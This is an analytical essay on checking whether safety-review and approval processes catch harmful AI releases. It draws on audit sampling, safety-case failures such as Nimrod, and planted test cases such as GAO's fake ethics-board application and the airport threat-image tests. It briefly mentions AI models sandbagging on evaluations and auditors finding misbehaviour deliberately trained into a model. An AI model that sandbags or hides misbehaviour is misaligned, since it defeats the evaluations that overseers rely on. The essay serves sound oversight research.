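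METR still agreed in May that a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very unlikely. But it called the report's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It was persuaded by its own tests and by months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. METR had also written in March that it would have been less confident without several weeks of uneventful deployment. Its confidence came partly from waiting for outcomes, which reviewing the argument is supposed to make unnecessary. An approval process that decides before release can't use evidence from deployment.

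The autumn reviews varied greatly in depth. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" because they used only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

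By then, a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Better access for evaluators doesn't necessarily let the public see more. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the November review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

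Anthropic also had the right to veto the March, May and October reviews. A developer with that right could suppress the worst reviews and leave a misleadingly good public record. But in March and May, METR was free to reveal that it was conducting a review, so people might have noticed if one wasn't published.

### Flaws found and flaws missed

Counting the review of DeepMind's case, at least six outside reviews of frontier AI safety arguments have been published. They show that reviewers find real flaws and that developers fix some of them. We can't calculate from them what share of the flaws reviewers catch, because nobody has a complete list. A reviewer who found 12 of 15 flaws could write the same report as one who found 12 of 100.

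The overall verdicts aren't much help either. METR agreed in at least four of its five reviews that the risk was low, but a reviewer who agreed with everything would have said the same. Even if we knew that all six reviews had reached the right conclusion, the 95% upper bound on the rate of wrong conclusions would be 39%.

The calculation that estimates how many harmful cases two panels both missed would also estimate how many flaws two reviewers both missed, if they list flaws separately, as the DeepMind reviewers did on their first reading. The estimate would probably be too low, because reviewers tend to find the same obvious flaws and miss the same subtle ones.

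AI can produce many more doubts for reviewers to consider. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) draws on 171 AI-generated doubts, called defeaters, about two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage. Human reviewers assessed the quality of each defeater. Their assessments help measure how many of the AI's doubts are worth considering, but not how many real flaws it missed.

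Measuring a catch rate requires knowing the flaws in advance. Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, inserted nine major errors into a paper and sent it to about 600 medical journal reviewers, who found an average of 2.6, or 29%. People who spend months on a safety case may do far better than people who spend a few hours on a manuscript, but none of the six AI reviews had a known set of flaws to check against.

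Anthropic has cited a related test, in which auditors found misbehaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. METR didn't find this very reassuring, because the misbehaviour was common and easy to trigger. Finding obvious flaws wouldn't show that the auditors could find rare or well-hidden ones.

### Nimrod and the evidence from older industries

Engineers in older industries have used safety cases for decades, and at least one approved case failed badly. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had written a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

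Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) called the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Careful work would have revealed the fire risk that led to the crash, but the safety case missed it. QinetiQ had signed off the work without properly reading the reports.

People involved in the Nimrod case had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been flying for over 30 years. This assumption weakened the review that should have tested it. METR's reliance on a model's uneventful deployment carries some of the same risk, although METR disclosed how much it relied on this and also looked hard for flaws in the argument.

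Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases, not abolish them. The crash is strong evidence that a safety case can fail when nobody seriously challenges it, but we can't estimate how often they fail from a single failure. We also don't know how many accidents good safety cases have prevented. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) warned that more and more industries were adopting safety cases with little evidence that they work.

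NASA researchers have raised the same problem about software safety standards. Graydon and Holloway's *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* (2015) reports on a workshop about how to test whether such standards work. It argues that relying on an untested standard is already an experiment, and that the experiment is unplanned if nobody collects the data. A proper test would be difficult because accidents are rare and engineers seldom build the same system twice, once with the standard and once without. Parts of the process would be easier to test, such as whether reviewers who follow a standard find more known flaws than reviewers who don't.

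### Putting a number on confidence

A manager deciding whether to approve a release may want to know how confident the reviewers are in the safety case as a whole. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate this for a small part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The conclusion of that part depends on all seven of its components. If the components are independent and each deserves confidence $q$, overall confidence is $q^7$. A more cautious method, which doesn't require independence, subtracts the sum of the doubts from 1, giving $1 - 7(1-q)$.

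By either method, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in every component. If each component warrants 95% confidence, the conclusion warrants 70% by the first method and 65% by the second. A full safety case is much longer. With 100 necessary components, each would need about 99.95% confidence for the conclusion to reach 95%.

Confidence in a safety claim depends on how the argument for it is structured. Two separate arguments for the same claim, each with an 80% chance of being sound, would together give 96% confidence if they failed independently. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest that using diverse arguments could help. But if both arguments depend on the same tests, a model that sandbags on those tests could undermine both.

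Someone also has to estimate the numbers for the components. Barrett, Fox and colleagues used language models to simulate a panel of experts so that such estimates would be reproducible. Reproducible estimates can still be wrong, and the researchers found it hard to put a number on confidence, though trying to do so can improve the safety case. The DeepMind reviewers chose not to publish numerical scores for the evidence because the inputs were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

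Graydon and Holloway tested the idea more broadly in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). They examined 12 published methods, most of which the inventors had supported with a worked example instead of an experiment. They altered the inventors' examples and got implausible results from every method. A confidence score may still help reviewers find the weakest part of an argument, but it would be a mistake to approve a release because the score is above 95%.

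### Combining the argument with a clean record

A safety case can also supply the prior for a Bayesian analysis. An ordinary prior assigns a probability to every possible harm rate, which is more than any safety case can justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, which grew out of work by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) on software reliability, the analyst states only one belief, such as 90% confidence that the harm rate is no higher than some low value. The analyst then uses the least favourable prior that fits this belief.

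Let $\theta$ be the confidence that the harm rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and let $b$ be the highest rate the organisation will tolerate. The least favourable prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$. It puts the rest just above $b$, because among intolerable rates that one is the most likely to produce a clean record. After $n$ cases without harm, the confidence that the rate is no higher than $b$ is at least

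$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

Suppose the tolerable harm rate among approved cases is 0.2%. By the rule of three, an organisation needs about 1,500 approved cases without harm to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, which takes 3.3 years at 450 cases a year. Now suppose its safety cases justify some confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.02%.

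| Prior confidence in a rate of 0.02% or less | Clean cases needed for 95% confidence in 0.2% or less | Years at 450 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,634 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 865 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 415 | 0.9 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

Prior confidence of 90% reduces the wait to less than a year, but prior confidence of 50% does not shorten it, because the method assumes the worst case for the remaining 50%.

An obvious objection is that the result now depends mostly on the prior. In the 90% row, the 415 clean cases raise confidence by only five percentage points, so the safety case has to justify the initial 90%. If it justified only 70%, the same 415 cases would support 83% confidence instead of 95%, and the organisation would need 1,164 clean cases to reach 95%. Littlewood and Strigini's engineers had the same difficulty, since they had to be nearly convinced before their test began.

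Defenders of the method can answer that any decision to approve a system rests on prior beliefs, and that it is better to have one stated number that others can challenge. That is a good reason to use the method, but it doesn't justify the choice of 90%. For that, reviewers would need a record of being right about nine times in ten when they said they were 90% sure. They could build that record on smaller claims in safety cases that can be checked within weeks, such as whether a payment limit works or whether all five employees really changed their answers, but not on catastrophes. A good record on the smaller claims would be some evidence that the reviewers' confidence matches their accuracy, though they might still be overconfident about rare disasters.

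## Re-examining a random sample of approved cases

Four person-months is too long to spend on each of 450 approvals a year. A quicker check is to pick some approved cases at random and have someone who took no part in the decisions re-examine the files. Financial auditors do something similar when they can't check every payment, and their standards cover how many to check.

### How auditors choose a sample size

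In attribute sampling, the auditor answers a yes-or-no question about each file, such as whether a manager approved the payment. The auditor first sets a tolerable rate, the highest share of bad files they could accept, and seeks assurance that the true rate is no higher (ISA 530, the international standard, as issued by Britain's audit regulator, the FRC). They also need an expected rate, the share of bad files they expect to find, because allowing for a few bad files requires a larger sample.

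The third choice is the risk of wrong acceptance, which is the chance that the sample looks fine when too many files are bad. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for audits of American listed companies, gives 5% to 10% as an example. Auditors can also wrongly reject a good set of files, but IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022) treats that as less serious because it usually leads only to extra work.

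The smallest samples come from discovery sampling, where the auditor expects no bad files and investigates further if even one turns up. If a share $r$ of the files is bad, keeping the chance that $n$ random files are all good at or below 5% requires

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}$$

which is the rule of three worked backwards, from a rate to a number of files.

| Tolerable rate | Files to read if none turns out bad | Files to read if one does |
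|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

AS 2315 gives nearly the same example. If the tolerable deviation rate is 5%, a sample of 60 files with no deviations is enough, but two deviations may be too many. Auditors can look up the upper limit on the deviation rate for a finished sample in McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures from the sampling guide of the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. For 300 files, the limit is 1.0% for no deviations, 1.6% for one and 2.1% for two. The American housing department's audit guide, HUD (2011), accepts 90% confidence, so auditors using it need only 48 files for a 5% rate.

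A tolerable rate of 5% would be far too high for most AI gates, since 5% of 450 approvals is about 22 harmful cases. Auditors can accept that rate partly because they have other checks. AS 2315 includes a formula that multiplies the chances of each check failing. In one example, a client's controls miss half of serious errors and the auditor's other tests miss 30% of what remains. The auditor can then accept a 33% chance that the sample misses them too, because $0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.33$ is about 5%. By that reasoning, an AI gate with two other equally reliable checks could read 110 files instead of 299. But the multiplication works only if the checks fail independently, and a product team, a review panel and an auditor who all trust the same test results can all make the same mistake.

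### When there are only 450 files

The standard sample sizes assume a large number of files, and most AI gates don't have one. If $H$ of $N$ approved cases are harmful, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none of them is

$$\binom{N-H}{n} \bigg/ \binom{N}{n}$$

For 450 approved cases, this gives:

| Harmful cases among the 450 | Files to read for a 95% chance of including at least one | Share of all files |
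|---|---|---|
| 10 | 116 | 26% |
| 5 | 202 | 45% |
| 3 | 284 | 63% |
| 2 | 349 | 78% |
| 1 | 428 | 95% |

With five harmful cases, the formula for large populations gives 269 files, more than a population this small requires. With one harmful case, the formula gives 1,347 files, about three times as many as there are. The correct number, 428, is still nearly all of them, because the chance of including that case equals the share of files read. A tolerable rate of 0.1% has no practical meaning here, since 0.1% of 450 is less than half a case. An organisation that strict has to check that no approved case is harmful, which means reading nearly all the files.

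These smaller samples are also enough only for judging decisions already made. If a perfect reader checks all 450 files and finds no mistakes, then all 450 approvals were right, but they still leave an upper bound of 0.66% on the rate of harmful approvals among next year's cases. A company deciding whether to withdraw a product needs to know only about the past approvals, while a regulator deciding whether to trust the reviewers needs the bound on future ones.

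Sampling approved files won't find products that nobody submitted. Auditors have the same difficulty with sales that a client left out of its books, and AS 2315 suggests starting from shipping documents. Reviewers of an AI approval process can similarly sample from the list of products in use and check that each one has a file. Under the standard, auditors ordinarily count a missing file as a deviation. Doing the same here would also stop a product team from benefiting from lost paperwork.

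### What a second reader can see

A second reader can look for mistakes in the review but doesn't observe harm. They may find that the reviewers broke a rule, for instance by approving a product without a required test. AS 2315 warns that such deviations often do no damage. For example, a payment without the required signature may still be proper. The reader may also think the decision was wrong, but that is an opinion, and ethics committees often disagree about the same application.

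It probably helps to read each file twice. The first reading tests the reviewers' judgement, so the reader should see only the information the reviewers had, without their decision. The second reading adds anything learned since, such as new attacks on similar products, and comes closer to establishing whether the case is harmful. A case that looks dangerous only on the second reading still counts as a miss, but retraining the reviewers may not be the right response.

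Readers also raise false objections. If a reader wrongly objects to 2% of harmless cases, they would object to about six in a sample of 299 harmless cases, so a test that allows no objections would almost always fail. Someone has to investigate each objection before it counts as a miss.

A reader who overlooks harmful cases causes the opposite problem. Auditors call errors like this non-sampling risk, and AS 2315 notes that an auditor can examine every transaction and still fail to notice a serious misstatement. If 1% of files are harmful and the reader spots 70% of those, only 0.7% of files are both harmful and recognised as such. The required sample rises from 299 to

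$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.01 \times 0.7)} \approx 427$$

If five of the 450 cases are harmful, the required sample rises from 202 to 290. If only one is harmful, even reading all 450 files gives only a 70% chance of finding it.

Blind spots that the reader shares with the original reviewers are a worse problem. The 70% might be an average over familiar dangers, which the reader always recognises, and unfamiliar ones, which they never do. The reviewers have probably blocked most of the familiar dangers already, so the harmful cases among the approved files will mostly be unfamiliar. A second reader with the same training could read every file and find none of them. A larger sample can't fix this, but a reader with different expertise or new tests of the product might.

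### Estimating what two readers both missed

Two readers who work separately can use the animal-counting method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many harmful cases they both missed. Suppose one finds six harmful cases and the other five, and three are the same. The estimated total is then

$$\frac{6 \times 5}{3} = 10$$

Together the readers found eight different cases, so about two remain.

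With so few cases, the estimate is very rough. It would be 15 if the readers had found two of the same cases and 7.5 if they had found four. Even if there are ten harmful cases and the readers' mistakes are unrelated, readers who find six and five cases will have exactly three in common only 48% of the time.

The estimate is usually too optimistic when both readers find the same cases hard, even if they never speak to each other. Suppose 20 approved cases are harmful, ten obviously and ten subtly, and each reader spots 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones.

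| Average result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Found by each reader | 10 |
| Found by both | 8.2 |
| Found by at least one | 11.8 |
| Estimated total | 12.2 |
| True total | 20 |

The method suggests that the readers have missed almost nothing, when they have missed eight of the 20.

Software engineers have tested such estimates, because several inspectors often check the same document for defects. Briand, El Emam and colleagues used data from actual inspections in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2000). When there were too few inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and it could substantially underestimate the number of defects. They recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

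An organisation with only two readers should therefore treat the estimate as closer to a minimum. If the readers find mostly different cases, there are probably many more that neither found.

### Reading the risky files first

Most approved cases are probably harmless, so someone reviewing a purely random sample spends most of their time on harmless cases. Under AS 2315, auditors examine every item for which they can't accept the risk of sampling. They can divide the rest into groups of similar items, which the FRC's text of ISA 530 calls stratification, and sample from each group.

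Suppose an organisation rates 50 of its 450 approved cases as high risk. A reader goes through all 50 and finds three harmful cases, then reads 100 of the other 400 at random and finds one. The simple average is four in 150, which would mean 12 harmful cases among the 450. That is too high because the sample contains too many risky files. To correct this, the organisation gives each harmful case it finds a weight of one divided by that case's chance of selection, $\pi_i$:

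$$\text{estimated harmful cases} = \sum_i \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

Each of the three high-risk cases counts once, and the lower-risk case counts as four, so the estimate is seven. The estimate is correct on average even if the risk ratings are poor, as long as every file has a known chance of selection above zero.

Any single estimate can still be far off. Even if the reader had found nothing in the 100 lower-risk files, there could still be ten harmful cases among all 400 in that group. Suppose there are ten, and the risk score rated them lower-risk because the company wrote it before it had any AI agents. Someone who reads only high-risk files will never find them. Also reading 40 lower-risk files, chosen at random, would turn up at least one of the ten about 66% of the time. An organisation should therefore always read some files that it expects to be harmless.

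### From a miss rate to a catch rate

Lawyers use a similar check in large lawsuits. Software may sort a company's documents, and the lawyers discard those it rates as irrelevant. They can then read a random sample of the discards to estimate what share were relevant after all, which is called the elusion rate.

Suppose the lawyers discard 900,000 documents, read a random 3,000 of them and find 15 relevant ones. The elusion rate is 0.5%, which implies about 4,500 relevant documents in the whole discarded pile. If the search had found 50,000 relevant documents, it would have caught about 92% of all the relevant documents, but only about 31% if it had found 2,000, even though the elusion rate is the same in both cases.

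Re-reading approved cases likewise gives a miss rate, which can be low because teams submitted few harmful cases. To estimate the catch rate, the second reader also has to judge the blocked cases, preferably mixed in with the approved ones so that the reader applies the same standard to both. Lawyers have an easier job because they can usually tell whether a document is relevant by reading it, while a reviewer may not be able to tell from a file whether a product would hurt anyone.

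### What inspectors find in audits

Audit regulators have long re-examined professional judgements, and some publish the results. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, reviews parts of selected audits and counts those where the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Its *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits. Inspectors chose 48 for their risk, 12 at random and four to study current topics. Eight audits were deficient, all among the 48 chosen for risk.

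The table combines these results with those from three PCAOB (2026) reports: *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP*, *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* and the matching report on Ernst & Young (EY).

| Inspection year | Deficient risk-based picks | Deficient other picks | All deficient audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 47 of 171 (27%) | 12 of 59 (20%) | 59 of 230 (26%) |
| 2024 | 45 of 192 (23%) | 5 of 63 (8%) | 50 of 255 (20%) |
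| 2025 | 19 of 192 (10%) | 1 of 64 (2%) | 20 of 256 (8%) |

Over the three years, inspectors found deficiencies in 20% of the audits they considered risky and 10% of the others, so their risk ratings seem to be useful. FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports a different result in Britain. The regulator added a sample of lower-risk audits at the six largest firms, and they did not differ significantly in quality from the high-risk ones. An organisation therefore shouldn't assume its risk score works until it has compared the two groups itself.

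A deficient audit also doesn't necessarily mean that harm occurred. Inspectors did not classify the auditor's opinion as incorrect in any of the 14 deficient audits at KPMG, Deloitte and EY in 2025. The PCAOB explains that its inspectors often can't tell whether a company's accounts are wrong, because they see only the auditor's papers and the company's public disclosures. One company whose PwC audit was part of the 2025 inspection had to restate its accounts, but for reasons unrelated to the inspection.

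The fall from 20% to 8% in one year is hard to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of such a drop happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. It suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient, since the government has replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget, but acknowledges that this is speculation. EY credits the fall in its own rate, from 28% to 5%, to a \$1 billion investment in technology and staff (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). Two smaller firms also improved, BDO from 60% to 34% and Grant Thornton from 48% to 33%, which fits either explanation. The PCAOB cautions that results aren't necessarily comparable between years, because it inspects a different mix of audits each time.

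An AI company would face the same question if its second readers began to object less often. It could find out by mixing some files from earlier years into the new sample. If the readers now accept files that their predecessors rejected, they have probably become more lenient.

Inspectors elsewhere also find plenty of problems:

- Regulators in 52 jurisdictions had at least one finding in 35% of inspected audits, according to IFIAR's *2025 Annual Survey of Inspection Findings* (2026). The figure had been 47% in 2014 and 26% in 2022, as Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* notes.
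- In Britain, 21% of 116 audits needed more than limited improvements in 2025/26, and three needed significant ones.
- Among American brokerage firms, 66% of the audits inspected in 2025 had faults, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

These rates suggest how often a careful second look at skilled work finds something. They don't show which country has the best auditors, because the definitions differ and many of the audits were risky ones. If a second reader of AI approvals objects to nothing in 60 files, the reader may be missing problems. Even at the Big Four's 8%, the chance of finding nothing in 60 files would be less than 1%.

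### Illinois's audits of AI developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier AI developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that, from 2028, an outside auditor must assess each developer's internal controls and compliance with the law every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from having companies document how they manage risk to having them demonstrate that their processes work as intended.

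The Senate's text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

These are good protections, but they don't make the audit a test of the developer's approval decisions. The auditor has to report whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. The text sets no tolerable rate or sample size for approvals, and it doesn't require the auditor to re-examine any approval decision. A developer has to describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding to deploy a model. An auditor could confirm that every such review took place without learning whether any reached the right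 conclusion.

Sampling will hardly matter at these companies because they release so few models. If a developer approves 12 in a year, the auditor can review all of them. Even if all 12 decisions were sound, the upper bound on the rate of bad ones would still be 22%, so the audit will be most useful if it examines each decision in depth.

### AI systems as second readers

AI may make it affordable to re-read every file. If an expert needs a day per file, 450 files take one person about two years. An AI system could read them overnight. At \$20 a file, which is a guess and probably a high one, the total would be \$9,000. Claude reviewed far more in Anthropic's search for break-ins, which covered 9.2 million flagged transcripts.

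Reading every file removes sampling risk, but the reader can still make mistakes. Suppose five of the 450 approved cases are harmful, and an AI reads them all and flags 80% of the harmful cases and 10% of the harmless ones. It flags about 49 files, four of them harmful, whereas 49 files picked at random would include only about 0.5 harmful cases on average. But one harmful case remains among the 401 files the AI didn't flag, and an expert would have to read 381 of those for a 95% chance of including it. So the AI greatly reduces the number of files an expert must read to find harmful cases, but hardly reduces the number needed to show that none are left.

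The AI may also miss the same problems as the reviewers, especially if the product team wrote its submission with the same model or the reviewers relied on that model's summary. A model from another developer would probably be more independent, though models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes. Running one model ten times mostly repeats its errors. The organisation should hide the original decision from the AI and give an expert a random sample of the files the AI didn't flag. The expert will then find some of the dangerous cases the AI missed, but not those that neither of them recognises as dangerous.

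## Submitting test cases known to be harmful

A second reader can find a harmful case only if a product team submitted one. A tester can instead write a harmful submission, send it through the process as if it were real, and see whether the reviewers stop it. The tester knows the right answer in advance, and so learns the result as soon as the reviewers decide.

### Escaping the base rate

The tester supplies the harmful cases, so it doesn't matter how rare real ones are. Supporting a catch rate above 95% requires 59 test cases, all of them caught. These would add only 13% to one year's 450 reviews. Ordinary submissions would take 13 years to supply 59 harmful cases at a base rate of 1%, and 131 years at 0.1%.

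Planted cases also avoid the problem of unknown outcomes, because they are already known to be harmful, so blocking one is always correct. Nobody has to release anything dangerous to test the reviewers, as long as someone outside the panel can stop any planted case they approve.

Most of the work is in writing the test cases. If a convincing submission takes one person two weeks, 59 of them take well over two years. It makes sense to start with a few, because a bad process will soon miss several. Reviewers who catch 95% of harmful cases would miss three or more of the first five only about 0.1% of the time.

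### One fictitious study, three boards

From January 2008 to March 2009, GAO ran an undercover test of research ethics boards using a single planted case, and Kutz (2009) reported the results to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. GAO's investigators invented a gel to be left in women's abdomens after surgery and asked three independent boards to approve a trial on patients. The gel matched several of the FDA's examples of high-risk devices, and the application was vague about important parts of the study.

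| Board | Decision | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Coast IRB | Approved 7–0, after changes to the consent form | "probably very safe" |
| Second board | Turned away by staff, who asked for the results of the animal tests | "awful" |
| Third board | Rejected unanimously | "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" |

GAO withdrew the application from the second and third boards after their first response, because its investigators couldn't answer the boards' questions. A more expert applicant might have got further.

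One of the three boards approved the study, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of boards that would approve it runs from 1% to 91%. The three also weren't a random sample, because GAO picked boards with light paperwork requirements. Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, asked at the congressional hearing why GAO hadn't tested 40 or 50 boards. That was a fair point about measurement, since if 13 of 40 boards had approved the study, the interval would have been about 19% to 49%.

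One approval still exposed a weakness in the system, because an applicant needs only one. Kutz told the hearing that a real company could probably have ignored the two rejections. If each board had a one-in-three chance of approving the study, an applicant who tried three boards would succeed about 70% of the time. An FDA official replied that a real trial of this device would also have needed the agency's permission. But Coast had accepted a false statement that the FDA had already cleared the gel, so a dishonest applicant might have skipped that step too.

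The hearing record, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2009), also covers Coast's past decisions. Representative Edward Markey counted 356 proposals over five years in documents Coast had supplied, and said the board had approved all of them. In the figures, only one of 2,492 votes by board members was against a proposal, and the board approved that proposal anyway. Another member of Congress put the total number of proposals at 352. Dueber said Coast had approved more studies than Markey counted, and believed it had declined some, but didn't know how many.

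A record of 356 approvals and no refusals is stronger evidence that a board approves everything if harmful proposals are common. Suppose a good board refuses 80% of harmful proposals and no others. If 0.1% of proposals are harmful, the good board has a 75% chance of refusing none of the 356. If 1% are harmful, the chance is 6%. A test case known to be harmful is equally informative however rare harmful proposals are. The good board would approve it 20% of the time and a board that approves everything would always approve it, so an approval is five times as likely if the board approves everything.

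The unanimous vote is also weaker evidence of careful review than it seems. According to the subcommittee's chairman, the head of Coast's board hadn't read the full application and had relied on the recommendation of the doctor who reviewed it. The seven votes may therefore have mostly reflected that doctor's opinion.

The test was flawed because GAO never established that the gel was harmful. At the hearing, Dueber presented a toxicology report, finished the day before, that found no sound scientific basis for calling the ingredients unsafe at the proposed dose. Members of Congress objected that the application specified only 2.5% of the gel's contents. When asked whether the gel was dangerous, Kutz admitted he didn't have the expertise to say. The better criticism of Coast is that it approved the study without seeing evidence of safety, which would be a mistake even if the gel were harmless.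 Testers can avoid this argument by writing down what is wrong with each planted case and having outside experts confirm it before reviewers see the case.

Coast didn't discover the deception for about four months, until a letter from Congress prompted its staff to check the application, which took them a few hours. The company then changed its procedures to verify applicants' credentials and FDA clearances. It said in a statement, quoted in ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials*, that it had been "mistaken despite the best of intentions". So a single planted case can lead to useful repairs even when it provides almost no information about the catch rate.

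### People miss more when targets are rare

The simplest way to run such a test would be to give the reviewers planted cases and ask them to find the harmful ones. This would probably overestimate their catch rate, because people search differently when they expect to find something.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 by asking volunteers to look for targets on a screen. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* gives the miss rates:

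| Share of screens with a target | Targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and many later experiments have found it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average shift may be somewhat exaggerated.

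The effect may be severe for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of an airport-scanner game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

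Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a hospital's breast screening service. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases were planted, and none reported recognising one. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where they knew they were reading for a study.

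| | Normal work, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers during normal work, and all six laboratory readers found seven of those 15. The setting changed along with the prevalence, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. When testing an approval process, the size of the error matters more than its cause. A laboratory test would have put this hospital's catch rate at 88%, but the rate in daily work was about 70%.

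Planted cases should therefore arrive one at a time among real ones, which is much easier at a hospital than at a company. The 50 planted cancers raised the share of mammograms showing cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, which implies they were mixed with roughly 7,000 real mammograms. If a company with 450 submissions a year and a 1% base rate planted 59 harmful cases in one year, about 12% of its submissions would be harmful. To keep that share below 2%, the company could plant only four or five a year. Planting all 59 would then take 13 years, as long as it would take to receive 59 real harmful cases.

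This removes much of the advantage of planted cases at a 1% base rate, but only if reviewers have to work under realistic conditions. A company could let harmful cases make up a larger share of those reviewed and treat the result as optimistic. Or 13 companies could each plant four or five cases in the same year and pool the results. This would measure their average catch rate, but not each company's own.

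### Threat images at airports

Airports routinely test screeners with a system called threat image projection, which inserts an artificial picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, the system immediately reveals that the image was artificial. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take remedial training (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*).

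Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require threat image projection. They warn that some of the inserted images look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. A screener who learns to spot badly inserted images will score well without getting better at finding guns.

Regularly planting targets can also help people find real ones. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of screens had a T. The students found more of those Ts when the researchers mixed in extra screens that always had a T and gave feedback on the extra screens.

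A second experiment tested whether this help extends to other targets by having students look for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, the students got better at finding Ts but not Os. In a third experiment, one letter made up 80% of the planted targets. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling that letter and didn't inspect more of the screen overall, which may explain why the help didn't extend to the other letter.

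The participants were students looking for letters, but something similar could happen in an approval process. If most planted cases concern privacy, reviewers may get better at finding privacy problems but not other harms. The organisation's score on planted cases would then rise while its catch rate for other harms stayed the same.

The benefits aren't guaranteed even for familiar targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce misses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into simulated breast screening raised sensitivity no more than having two people screen each case. Airports and hospitals therefore have good reason to use test cases to measure staff performance, but weaker evidence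 that the cases improve it.

### From screens to committees

People doing a visual search look at each picture for a few seconds. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that some misses happen because people get used to pressing the "nothing here" button and press it too quickly. An approval panel has more time to catch such a slip, because its members read documents, ask questions and discuss the answers, sometimes for weeks.

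A reviewer who has approved 200 harmless products in a row may review the next one less carefully, and the other members may rely on that reviewer's summary. Coast's board didn't ask for the animal test results, although it had time to do so.

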